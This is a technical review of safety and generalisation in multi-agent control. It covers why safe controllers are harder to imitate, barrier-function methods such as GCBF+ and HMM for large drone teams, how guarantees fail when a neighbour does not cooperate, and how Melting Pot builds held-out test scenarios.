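Suppose a drone's target is 4 metres away, with a pillar halfway there, and the drone must stay 50 centimetres from the pillar's centre. If the target moves 10 centimetres, from just left of the line through the pillar to just right of it, a drone that ignores the pillar changes its heading by about 1.4 degrees. A drone that takes the shortest safe route switches from passing on the left to passing on the right, which changes its initial heading by 29 degrees. For smaller movements across the line, the first change shrinks towards zero but the second stays near 29 degrees, so the initial heading of the shortest safe route, as a function of target position, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

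A large Lipschitz constant makes learning from examples harder. If a learner reuses the controller of the nearest training task, at distance $\delta$, its error is at most $\mathrm{Lip}(K)\,\delta$. If the constant is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires training tasks ten times as close together, which means about a hundred times as many for targets spread over a floor. Neural networks interpolate better than nearest-task reuse, but the results that Slutzky and colleagues cite also link the Lipschitz constant to the difficulty of generalising.

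They prove their theorem for a system simple enough to analyse exactly, in which the state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \big( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \big).$$

Here $u$ is the action and $w$ is a disturbance such as wind. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ the effect of actions, and $D$ the effect of disturbances. $R$ sets the penalty on actions, and $Q$ sets the penalty on each deviation from zero. $Q$ defines the task, and the other matrices stay fixed.

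Without a safety requirement, the disturbances are random with zero mean, and the best controller is the classical linear-quadratic regulator, $u = K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)\,x$. With the requirement, an opponent picks the worst disturbances within a fixed total energy, and $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ is the controller that minimises the resulting cost. This is $H_\infty$ (H-infinity) robust control. "Safe" here means limiting the damage from disturbances, rather than staying within a cost budget or avoiding forbidden states.

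The theorem bounds one Lipschitz constant by the other:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

$\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a state, and $\alpha$ is an alignment factor between 0 and 1. As $\lVert A\rVert$ approaches zero, the coefficient grows without limit.

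The one-dimensional case shows where the factor $1/\lVert A\rVert$ comes from. Replace the matrices by positive numbers $a$, $b$, $r$ and $q$, with $a$ below 1. For small $q$, solving the two problems gives

$$u_{\text{unsafe}} \approx -\frac{a\,b}{r(1-a^2)}\,q\,x, \qquad u_{\text{safe}} = -\frac{b}{r(1-a)}\,q\,x.$$

The safe response to a change in $q$ is therefore $(1+a)/a$ times as steep, which is 11 times for $a = 0.1$. At that value, nine tenths of any deviation disappears by the next step, so the ordinary regulator needs to correct little whatever $q$ is. The opponent, however, can keep pushing in the same direction, so the safe controller has to counter the next push as well as what is left of the last one, and it has to push back harder as $q$ increases. For $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the theorem guarantees only a factor of 3.3, so its bound holds here but is loose.

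The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Stability margin.** $\lVert A\rVert$ must be below $1/(1 + \sqrt2 + \sqrt2\,\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)$, which is always less than 0.42. Left alone, the system must lose more than half of any deviation at every step.
- **Symmetry and commutation.** $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$. A change of coordinates then splits the dynamics into separate one-dimensional systems like the one above.
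- **Alignment.** The factor $\alpha$ equals 1 if a single one of these directions has the slowest decay, the strongest response to actions and the lowest price of acting, and is smaller otherwise. At least one direction that attains $\alpha$ must have some dynamics of its own ($A$ not zero there) and be exposed to disturbances.

### What the students learned

Slutzky and colleagues train a student network to copy a teacher on some tasks, then measure how far its actions differ from the teacher's on others. They do this with two teachers, one that accounts for safety and one that ignores it. Comparing imitation errors avoids weighing collisions against missed goals.

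The experiments covered linear systems and a simulated quadcopter with 40 target positions, 30 for training the student and 10 for testing it. One safe quadcopter teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversarial force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. In the language-model experiment, a small Llama model learned from GPT-5.2 to fill in customer records through a web browser. The safe teacher followed extra rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering an invalid phone number. The student trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six new ones.

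| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, student copies the controller | Safe | 1.21 | 1265.53 |
| Linear system, student copies the controller | Unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear system, student copies sampled actions | Safe | 2.16 | 4018.10 |
| Linear system, student copies sampled actions | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
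| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| Language model | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |

The language-model figures are percentages of actions that did not match the teacher's. The other figures are squared errors relative to the size of the teacher's output, multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 means a typical deviation of about 12% of the teacher's action, and 24.81 means about 5%.

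On unseen targets, the student of the cube-avoiding teacher had almost six times the error of the unsafe teacher's student, although both had copied their teachers closely on the training targets. The contrast was sharpest in the linear system, where the student that directly copied the safe controller fitted its 64,000 training tasks better than its counterpart but was about 90 times worse on new ones. For the language model, the error of the safe teacher's student rose by 9.5 percentage points on new tasks, against 1.2 points for the other student. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which required an exact text match, so a correct warning in different words counted as an error.

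### How far the argument reaches

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is the steeper one when the coefficient is less than one. In the simulated systems that Slutzky and colleagues built to test the theorem, $\lVert B\rVert$ was 0.5, $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ was 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.9. These values give a coefficient of $0.243/\lVert A\rVert$, which is less than one when $\lVert A\rVert$ is above 0.243. The estimated ratio nevertheless stayed above one throughout, including in random systems that broke the assumptions. This is empirical support for the claim in small linear systems, not a proof. A real drone doesn't meet the first assumption, because it doesn't return to its course by itself after drifting off.

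The safe controller in this comparison is the one that gives the best achievable protection against the worst disturbances in each task. As designers accept weaker protection, it moves closer to the ordinary regulator, and in the limit the two coincide. A moderate safety requirement may therefore be much easier to generalise than the comparison suggests.

The Lipschitz constant is itself only a proxy for generalisation, as Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the worst pair of tasks, so one sharp switch can make it large even if the function may be easy to learn everywhere else. The experiments partly address this by measuring errors on new tasks, but those errors are not violation rates. A student can deviate from its teacher without hitting a cube, and even a slight deviation can cause a collision. The errors are also measured in situations that the teacher encountered, so they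 leave out what happens when the student's own mistakes lead it into different ones.

Another weakness is that the experiments only compare a teacher that has an extra safety requirement with one that doesn't. A requirement unrelated to safety, such as flying past a series of checkpoints, might also have made the teacher harder to copy. Without that control experiment, the results support a claim about complicated behaviour in general. Safe behaviour is often complicated, but it can be very simple. In the degenerate case, a drone that never takes off needs the same controller for every task, with a Lipschitz constant of zero.

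Finally, every student learned by imitation, whereas most of the multi-agent policies discussed so far learn from reward. Reward learning has a further problem. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) points out that agents rarely meet some states in training, and that making them meet every state can be infeasible. Dangerous states are likely to be among the rare ones, especially once a policy has begun to avoid them. If a team collides in one training episode in a thousand, it can learn about reaching the corners from all of a million episodes, but about collisions from only a thousand. Adding dangerous scenarios to training would help with this shortage, but it would help less if the correct behaviour is a steep function of the task. The linear experiment in which students copied controllers directly shows that steepness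 can cause trouble even when rarity is not an issue.

### From one agent to a team

Slutzky and colleagues experimented only with single agents, so any conclusion about teams is an inference. There is reason to expect the problem to be worse for teams. If four drones have to pass through the middle of a room one at a time, they can go in 24 different orders, and eight drones can go in 40,320. A small change in one drone's target can change which order is best, and several drones then have to change their behaviour together. Drones that ignore one another don't need this coordination, because each flies straight to its target however many others there are.

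The result would apply to the team only if its safe behaviour switched in this way, and a convention can prevent such switching. If all drones circle the middle of the room anticlockwise, a small change in a target changes each route only slightly, though the flights are longer. Training by reward would also have to produce the steep solution rather than a smoother one like this. The theorem could cover a team treated as one large linear system, but only with a central controller that has access to the full state, and a drone that acts on its own observations cannot run such a controller.

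The quadcopter experiment changed only the target, keeping the cubes and the drone's dynamics the same. The result therefore applies to new goals. It does not show whether safety also suffers more than skill when the layout, the number of agents or the policies of neighbouring agents change.

### When safety holds and task success falls

In other cases, task performance suffers instead of safety. Kenton and colleagues' blocker led to fewer catastrophes in unseen gridworlds than the plain DQN, but with more than 100 training grids it solved fewer of them. They suggest that the blocker was too cautious and vetoed harmless moves. OATML wrote in its post that the modifications did not reduce the share of grids solved, but this contradicts the paper's account of the blocker. Similarly, the reach rate of GCBF+ falls in larger teams.

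The structure of the controller can explain the difference. In Slutzky and colleagues' experiments, one network learns both the task and how to perform it safely, so it has to reproduce every sharp switch. A blocker or safety filter separates safety from the task. Whether the next move leads into lava does not depend on where the goal is, so the same rule can check moves for every goal. In the pillar example, the learned policy only has to fly towards the target, which is a smooth function of the task, and the filter supplies the sudden turn. When the filter is too strict, or the policy keeps proposing moves that the filter rejects, the agent stops or takes a detour and times out, where a policy without a filter might have collided.

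This explanation depends on a filter that is still correct in the new environment. Kwon and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on their unseen patients. The first applied fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin. It often gave worse results than no filter, because strong corrections overshot, later corrections reversed them, and glucose swung up and down. The second forecast glucose up to two hours ahead, using a learned model fitted to each patient's recent readings, and made actions with dangerous forecasts less likely. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised time in range under one standard algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, from 78.8% to 93.0% without changing the policy's parameters or training.

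Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the predictive filter, which requires forecasts to stay above 80, although the clinical limit is 70. If the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 over the forecast period with probability $1-\alpha$, then an action that passes keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. However, the filter only lowers the probability of actions that fail, so the policy can still choose one. The filter also stops checking forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Finally, it can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. When it was applied to the algorithm that had managed 37% time in range on its own training patient, time in range stayed below 46% in every group of patients.

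## Safety guarantees with more agents, more obstacles and different neighbours

A barrier function or safety filter protects a team in a new environment only if it is still valid there. Researchers have tried to prove this validity in advance for one kind of change, an increase in team size. A barrier function for eight drones takes eight positions and velocities as input, so it isn't defined for a thousand drones. One solution is to give every drone a copy of the same function and feed each copy information about only that drone's surroundings. Drones collide only with things close to them, so a proof about one drone and its neighbours might cover a team of any size.

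### One barrier function for any number of agents

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. It represents the team as a graph whose nodes are the agents and the points where their laser rangefinders (LiDAR) hit obstacles. An agent's neighbours are the nodes within its sensing radius $R$. Only a limited number of agents can fit within that radius without colliding, so the number of inputs to the barrier function has a fixed maximum, however large the team is. In the simulations, $R$ is 0.5 and each agent fits inside a circle of radius 0.05, so the centres of two agents must stay more than 0.1 apart. For a flat world with these dimensions, comparing areas shows that an agent can have at most 120 other agents within its sensing radius.

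Let $x_{\mathcal N_i}$ be the state of agent $i$ and its neighbours. A *graph control barrier function* $h$ must satisfy, for every agent,

$$\dot h(x_{\mathcal N_i}) + \alpha\, h(x_{\mathcal N_i}) \ge 0, \qquad \dot h(x_{\mathcal N_i}) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\big(f(x_j) + g(x_j)\,u_j\big).$$

Here $f$ describes how an agent moves when it takes no action, and $g$ describes how its action $u_j$ changes that motion. The inequality is the continuous-time version of the earlier barrier rule. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, $h$ may fall at a rate of at most 0.5 per second. The sum includes the neighbours' actions as well as the agent's own, so an agent cannot satisfy its condition without some cooperation from them.

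Changes of neighbour are the main obstacle to a proof. Suppose $h$ is 0.3 for a drone with two neighbours. A third drone comes within range, the list of inputs grows, and the function now returns −0.1. The drone has left the safe set without ever breaking the rule, because the rule limits how fast $h$ may change and this was a jump. The definition therefore adds two requirements: a neighbour at distance $R$ must contribute nothing to the value of $h$, and the slope of $h$ with respect to that neighbour's state must be zero. A weighted sum has both properties if its weights fade out properly:

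$$h(x_{\mathcal N_i}) = \xi_1\Big(\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\; \xi_2(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Any smooth functions can serve as $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. The weight $w$ and its slope both reach zero at distance $R$, so a new neighbour starts with no influence and gains it gradually as it approaches.

Zhang and colleagues implement $w$ with *attention*, a network component that scores each neighbour's importance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The proof requires these weights to reach zero at the sensing radius, but training does not force them to. The only support for this requirement is an observation about trained networks: the weights approached zero there in several plotted trajectories. Even then, the requirement can hold only approximately, because this kind of weight is always slightly positive.

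Theorem 1 assumes that $h$ meets the definition and that no agent is in a collision when every agent has $h \ge 0$. A team of any size $N$ that starts with $h \ge 0$ for every agent then stays free of collisions for all time, as long as the agents' joint actions keep satisfying the barrier condition and vary smoothly enough with the state. The proof divides time at the moments when any agent's set of neighbours changes. Between changes, $h$ has a fixed number of inputs, and the standard barrier argument shows that it stays non-negative. $h$ doesn't jump at a change, so the next interval also starts with $h \ge 0$ and the same argument applies. This argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, whereas the safety proof for an earlier version of the method covered only one fixed team size.

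The theorem does not establish that a function trained on eight agents meets the definition. In a team of eight, an agent has at most seven others around it, but the condition must hold for every neighbourhood that a larger team can form. The guarantee for larger teams therefore depends on whether the function meets the condition in crowded neighbourhoods, which training may never have produced. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the trained networks is difficult, if not impossible.

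### How GCBF+ learns the barrier and the policy

GCBF+ trains two networks together, one for $h$ and one for the policy. It also uses a *nominal controller*, a simple hand-written rule that steers each agent to its goal without avoiding anything in the way. Given the current $h$, a quadratic program finds the joint action closest to the nominal one that satisfies every agent's barrier condition. Solving it requires the state of the whole team, so an individual drone can't do this in flight. GCBF+ therefore solves it only during training, and trains the policy network to imitate the solutions using only information from each agent's own neighbourhood.

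The barrier network needs examples of safe and unsafe states. A state with a collision is unsafe, but a collision may also be unavoidable from a state without one, as when two drones meet head-on in a narrow corridor with too little room to brake. GCBF+ therefore runs the current policy forward for $T$ time steps from each sampled state and labels the state safe only if no collision occurs. Collision-free states that lead to a collision in that time get no label. $T$ is 32 steps, or about one second, except in the simplest simulation, where agents can stop instantly and one step is enough.

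Shortening the horizon to 4 steps lowered the safety rate in one of the simulated worlds. With 64 steps every agent stayed safe, but only 98% reached their goals, apparently because the longer horizon needs more training. No finite horizon is fully reliable, because the labels miss any collision beyond it. The labels also depend on how the neighbours behave. Every agent in these forward runs follows the policy in training, so "safe" means safe among agents following that policy.

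The two networks then minimise a loss with four parts, where $[y]^+$ means $y$ if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathcal L = \eta_1 \sum_{\text{all}} \big[\epsilon - \dot h - \alpha h\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{safe}} \big[\epsilon - h\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \big[\epsilon + h\big]^+ + \eta_2 \sum_{\text{all}} \lVert \pi - \pi_{\text{QP}} \rVert.$$

The first part penalises breaches of the barrier condition, the second penalises values of $h$ that are too low in safe states, and the third penalises values that are too high in unsafe states. The margin $\epsilon = 0.02$ makes the network satisfy each inequality with a little to spare. The last part keeps the policy $\pi$ close to its teacher $\pi_{\text{QP}}$.

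The earlier version's loss instead penalised the policy for straying from the nominal controller. If a pillar stands between a drone and its goal, the nominal controller flies the drone into it, so this part of the loss conflicted with the others, and the weight $\eta_2$ determined whether safety or progress suffered. The teacher in GCBF+ already avoids the pillar, so all four parts of the loss can approach zero together. Safety and progress can still conflict in the task itself, as the results in crowded worlds show.

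### Tests with up to 1,024 agents

Zhang and colleagues trained the method in five simulated worlds, three flat and two three-dimensional, with 8 agents and 8 obstacles. They then tested it in larger and more crowded ones, averaging each result over 96 runs. In the first set of tests they removed the obstacles, kept the area fixed and raised the number of agents from 8 to 1,024. In the second they used 256 or 1,024 agents and added up to 128 obstacles. The sizes of the test areas allow a comparison of density, meaning agents or obstacles per unit of area or volume:

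| Most crowded version of each test | Agent density relative to training | Obstacle density relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, flat, simple dynamics, 1,024 agents | 32 times | none |
| No obstacles, flat, cars, 1,024 agents | 8 times | none |
| No obstacles, three-dimensional, 1,024 agents | 16 times | none |
| 128 obstacles, flat, 256 agents | 2 times | equal |
| 128 obstacles, flat, 1,024 agents | 2 times | one quarter |
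| 128 obstacles, three-dimensional, 256 agents | half | one quarter |
| 128 obstacles, three-dimensional, 1,024 agents | 0.6 times | 0.07 times |

In the four tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. This is the best result in the paper, but the obstacles were no denser than in training, and the agents were at most twice as dense. What each agent sensed was therefore close to what it had sensed in training, although the teams were up to 128 times as large.

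The tests without obstacles went much further. In the flat world with simple dynamics, a randomly placed agent in the middle had on average about a third of a neighbour during training and more than twelve in the densest test. GCBF+ remained the safest of the compared methods in the denser worlds. Zhang and colleagues summarise its per-agent safety rate as over 80% for more than 1,000 agents, so some 200 agents could still collide. With the more realistic, nonlinear dynamics of cars and Crazyflie drones, they report a success rate of over 55%.

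The share of agents that reached their goals fell as the worlds became more crowded. GCBF+ learns to deviate from the nominal controller only as far as safety requires, and the nominal controller cannot resolve deadlocks, such as four drones blocking one another in the middle of the room. InforMARL, a version of MAPPO with a graph network and a collision penalty, kept its reach rate near 100% because its reward for arriving encourages detours, but its safety rate dropped significantly. Agents that do arrive may be slow. In one world with 1,024 agents, about 90% reached their goals within ten times the time the nominal controller needed.

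The comparison with hand-written barriers favours learned ones. Computing all the agents' actions together on one central computer became too slow beyond 32 agents. When each agent computed its own actions, a cautious setting was about as safe as GCBF+ but left far more agents short of their goals. A less cautious setting required stronger corrections than the motors could deliver, which made the agents less safe.

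### Safety from a fixed controller

The theorem for GCBF+ depends on a network having learned a valid barrier. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* removes this dependence by leaving the safety rule out of the learning. Its method, HMM, has two levels. A learned policy gives each agent a nearby target position every eight time steps, and a fixed controller with no trainable parameters steers the agent there. The constraint between agent $i$ and a neighbour $j$ is

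$$h_{ij} = (r_{ij} + \delta_{ij})^2 - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2 \le 0, \qquad \delta_{ij} = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a_{ij}}.$$

The sign convention is the reverse of GCBF+'s, so negative values are safe. $p_i$ and $p_j$ are positions, $r_{ij}$ is the minimum separation, $d_0$ is a small buffer, $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other, and $a_{ij}$ is the available braking power. The required distance increases with $v$.

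The controller turns this inequality into an equation by adding a *slack variable* $\mu \ge 0$:

$$c = h + \mu = 0.$$

The slack is the margin that remains. If $h$ is −0.3, $\mu$ is 0.3, and at the edge of the safe set both are zero. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and every point on it corresponds to a safe state. The controller only has to keep the system on the surface, which it does by choosing actions whose effect is tangent to it. Its formula is

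$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J^{\dagger} c \;+\; \Phi\, u_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $u$ is the agent's action and $u_\mu$ controls how the slack changes. The drift $\psi$ is the rate at which the constraint would change if the agent took no action, including the effect of its neighbours' motion. $J$ describes how the agent's action and the slack control affect the constraint, and its pseudoinverse $J^\dagger$ converts a desired change in the constraint into an action. The first term cancels the drift. The second pulls the system back if numerical errors have moved it off the surface. The third takes $u_{\text{ref}}$, the action that would lead to the target, and keeps only the part along the surface, which the matrix $\Phi$ describes.

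Suppose, for example, that a drone sets its speed directly and has to stay on its side of a wall. The slack $\mu$ is then its distance from the wall, and it may shrink only at a rate that goes to zero as the slack does. If that rate is proportional to $\mu$, the projection multiplies the drone's desired speed towards the wall by $\mu^2/(1+\mu^2)$. The drone keeps 90% of that speed at 3 metres, half at 1 metre and 1% at 10 centimetres, so it never reaches the wall.

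The safety proof follows from the formula. The first term cancels the drift exactly, the second can only bring $c$ closer to zero, and the third cannot change $c$. An agent that starts with $c = 0$ therefore keeps $c = 0$, and since the slack is never negative, $h$ is never positive. If every agent keeps $c = 0$ for its own neighbours, no pair can collide. The calculation needs no optimiser. On the same hardware, training would take about 9 hours with this controller and about 137 hours with one that solves a quadratic program at each step.

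To separate the contributions of the two levels, the researchers tested a simple goal-seeking controller alone, then with the manifold controller, and then with the learned policy as well. They trained with three agents, and three obstacles in the flat tasks or six in the three-dimensional ones. The table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that were both safe and successful:

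| Task | Simple controller | With manifold controller | Full HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle steering | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones, linear dynamics | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
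| Crazyflie drones, full dynamics | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

Most of the safety comes from the fixed controller and, in four of the six tasks, much of the success comes from the learned policy. This fits the earlier explanation that a filter can generalise because the rule that prevents collisions doesn't depend on the goal. However, the filter can also reduce success. With bicycle steering, adding the manifold controller raised safety by 36 percentage points and lowered success by 4.5 points, and even with the full method, about a third of the agents stayed safe but didn't reach their goals.

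The researchers then raised the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21 while keeping the map the same size, which increased density up to sevenfold. HMM's safety rate stayed close to 100%, while the rates of the competing learned methods fell significantly. HMM also had the highest success rate in most of the tasks. These experiments used far smaller teams than those of GCBF+, but they were a stricter test of crowding by obstacles.

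Up to 1.4% of agents in the table had a collision, even though the method has a proof of safety. The paper attributes such collisions to four differences between the theory and the simulation. The controller acts in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous time. It considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles, so a fourth can come too close before the controller takes it into account. It estimates its neighbours' states from partial observations. Finally, an agent can exactly satisfy only as many active constraints as it has independent controls, which is two on a flat surface. The theorem therefore does not cover a drone with others closing in from three sides, a situation that becomes more common as density rises.

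### Two methods without a barrier

Def-MARL, which Zhang and colleagues presented a year after GCBF+, learns safety from experience and uses neither a barrier nor a filter. It gives the team an allowance $z$ for the total cost of the task, such as time or distance, and trains a policy that takes $z$ as an extra input. Training minimises the larger of two quantities,

$$\max\big\{V^h,\; V^\ell - z\big\},$$

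where $V^h$ is the worst constraint violation over the rest of the episode and $V^\ell$ is the remaining cost of the task. With a generous allowance, the first quantity is larger and the policy learns to avoid violations. With a tight one, the second dominates and the policy learns to save cost. In operation, each agent looks for the smallest allowance for which its network still predicts no violation. Since $z$ is only subtracted, it avoids the growing gradients of a Lagrange multiplier.

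Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL with 8 agents on a task with assigned goals and tested it with 32, 128 and 512. The per-agent safety rates were 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.5%. They enlarged the area along with the team, explicitly to avoid a distribution shift, so the result covers larger teams but not denser ones. The policy relies on a safety margin to absorb the prediction network's errors. In a task with three agents, the safety rate was 93.4% without the margin and 100% with the largest margin, but the larger margin also raised the task cost. The theoretical guarantee holds only if training finds the optimal policy and value functions, which the researchers don't claim for their networks.

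*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) uses the other definition of safety, a budget. Its method, SS-MARL, builds on the cost-limited updates of MACPO and adds a graph network through which agents pass messages to their neighbours. In the paper's comparison, each agent's expected number of collisions per episode must not exceed one. With three agents, the team averaged about two collisions per episode, which is within the per-agent budget. The paper still reports a success rate of 100%, because it counts an episode as a success when all agents arrive, whether or not they collided.

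Du and colleagues trained a policy with 3 agents and tested it with up to 96, again in an area that grew with the team. With 96 agents, the whole team still reached its goals in over 90% of episodes. They report fewer than five collisions per agent in these tests. That upper bound is well above the training budget of one, although the test episodes were twice as long. The result shows that navigation can scale to larger teams even where the learned limit on collisions may not.

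### What each guarantee assumes

The four methods promise different things, and each promise has its own conditions:

| | GCBF+ | HMM | Def-MARL | SS-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No collision at any time | No collision at any time | No violation, at the lowest task cost | Expected collisions within a budget |
| Model of motion | Known, and the same for all agents | Known, with each action moving only its own agent | A simulator is enough | A simulator is enough |
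| Start | $h \ge 0$ for every agent | Every agent on its constraint manifold | A state from which the team can stay safe | Drawn from the training distribution |
| Learned parts | A barrier valid in every neighbourhood | None, as far as safety is concerned | Optimal policy and value functions | Exact estimates of reward and cost |
| Neighbours | Actions that satisfy the shared barrier condition | Fully observed motion, and braking in an encounter | The same trained policy | The jointly trained policies |

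A change of environment can break these conditions even when the number of agents stays the same. If a drone's motors lose half their power, the model of its motion is wrong, and the drone may no longer be able to stop from a state that the barrier classifies as safe. Zhang and colleagues note that Def-MARL also leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. Requiring a safe start is also a restriction, since a drone that joins in mid-flight may appear too close to another for either to avoid a collision.

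HMM's condition on observation assumes that the controller can cancel the effect of its neighbours' motion using their positions and velocities. This is a strong assumption, because the braking distance in the constraint depends on the approach speed. The constraint's rate of change therefore depends on the neighbours' acceleration, which the controller cannot determine from positions and velocities at a single instant.

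### One neighbour that does not comply

The two drones in the narrow corridor show what happens when a neighbour breaks the last condition. They approach each other at 4 metres per second, and each can brake at 4 metres per second squared. For a pair of agents, HMM adds the two braking rates, so the braking distance without the small buffer is $4^2/(2 \times 8) = 1$ metre. With the minimum separation added, both must begin braking when they are 1.2 metres apart, as before.

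Suppose one drone runs different software and flies on at constant speed, while the other brakes as hard as it can from the required distance. The margin is based on both drones braking, so with only one braking, the approach speed falls half as fast. After 0.29 seconds the centres are 20 centimetres apart and the drones are still approaching each other at 2.8 metres per second, even though the braking drone followed its rule exactly. The theorem does not cover this case because it also requires that a sufficient action exists within the limits of the drone's motors, and here none does.

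If the complying drone had treated the other as an obstacle, it would have counted only on its own braking. The braking distance would have been $4^2/(2 \times 4) = 2$ metres, which is just enough for it to stop and back away at the other's speed. Among drones that do cooperate, this caution lowers the fastest safe head-on approach from about 2.7 to about 1.9 metres per second for each drone, given a sensing range of two metres. It also doesn't cover the case where the other drone accelerates towards the complying one at 4 metres per second squared, because braking then doesn't reduce the approach speed until one of them reaches its top speed.

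The safety guarantee in GCBF+ depends on a drone's neighbours because the barrier condition sums the effects of their motion and the drone's own on $h$. Suppose $h$ is 0.2 for some drone and $\alpha$ is 1, so $h$ may fall by up to 0.2 per second. The drone's own motion lowers it at a rate of 0.1, and a neighbour with the same policy would lower it by another 0.1, reaching the limit. A neighbour that flies straight on might lower it at 0.5, making the total three times the limit. The theorem requires only that the agents' joint actions satisfy the condition, so their controllers may differ. But the drones do not exchange their planned actions, and Zhang and colleagues state that the condition holds in operation if all other agents follow the policy from training.

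At first, the guarantee fails only for agents near the unfamiliar one. The proof follows each agent's own value of $h$, so agents that don't have the unfamiliar agent within their sensing radius still satisfy their conditions. Those near it do not, and their evasive manoeuvres can then disturb their own neighbours. The disturbance may die out after one or two agents in a sparse team but can travel further in a crowded one.

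A controller could avoid this dependence by treating every neighbour as uncooperative, but Zhang and colleagues note that this makes agents overly conservative. Treating obstacles as if they would cooperate leads to collisions. In the hand-written barriers they used for comparison, two agents each take responsibility for half of the required correction, while an agent that meets an obstacle takes all of it. An agent therefore has to know which kind of neighbour it is facing. GCBF+ labels each node as an agent, a goal or an obstacle point, and none of these labels fits a drone with unfamiliar software. If the drone were labelled an agent, others would expect it to cooperate, and if it were labelled an obstacle, it would appear stationary, because the LiDAR points carry positions but no velocities.

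The evidence on encounters with neighbours that follow a different policy is indirect. One of the methods compared with GCBF+ was model predictive control, in which each agent plans ahead by assuming that its neighbours will keep their current velocity. This method does not need neighbours to share a policy, but it relies on a crude prediction of their motion, and its success rate dropped significantly as the number of agents grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between predicted and actual motion, which was largest where agents could change velocity instantly. In drone trials, GCBF+ avoided a drone-sized obstacle that a person moved around, which is encouraging, but there was only one such obstacle.

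In the simulations that scale these four methods to larger teams, every agent runs the same policy, so the results show how safety changes with the number of agents and, in some cases, their density, but not how it changes when neighbours run a different policy. A direct test would replace one agent's controller, as Matiisen and colleagues did in their landmark task, and count collisions among the other agents.

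## How a generalisation score is built from held-out scenarios

Suppose a tester replaces one drone's controller with another company's software and flies the four-way swap 20 times in each of 50 held-out rooms. That produces 1,000 flight records. To get a score from them, the tester has to decide which scenarios to include, what to measure in each, how to put the results on a common scale and how to combine them. In symbols,

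$$x_c = \text{result in scenario } c, \qquad u_c = \frac{x_c - \ell_c}{h_c - \ell_c}, \qquad S = \text{combine}(u_{c_1}, \dots, u_{c_n}),$$

where $\ell_c$ and $h_c$ are a low and a high reference result for the scenario. Each decision can change which of two policies gets the higher score.

The most fully documented multi-agent example is Melting Pot, a suite of small grid-world games from DeepMind. Qiu and colleagues used it to test RPM.

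### Choosing the scenarios

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each scenario from two parts. The *substrate* is the physical setting: the map, the objects and the rules of the game. The *background population* is a set of agents the designers trained beforehand. The agents under test, the *focal population*, may train on the substrate without limit, but their parameters are frozen for the test, where they meet the background population for the first time. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

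Building a test environment by hand takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues avoid most of this work by putting new background agents into an existing game, which makes it a new task. They train each background agent with a reward for some chosen behaviour, and sometimes join several learned behaviours with a short script. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one background agent cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as intended. The test therefore covers only the kinds of background agent that the designers thought of and managed to train.

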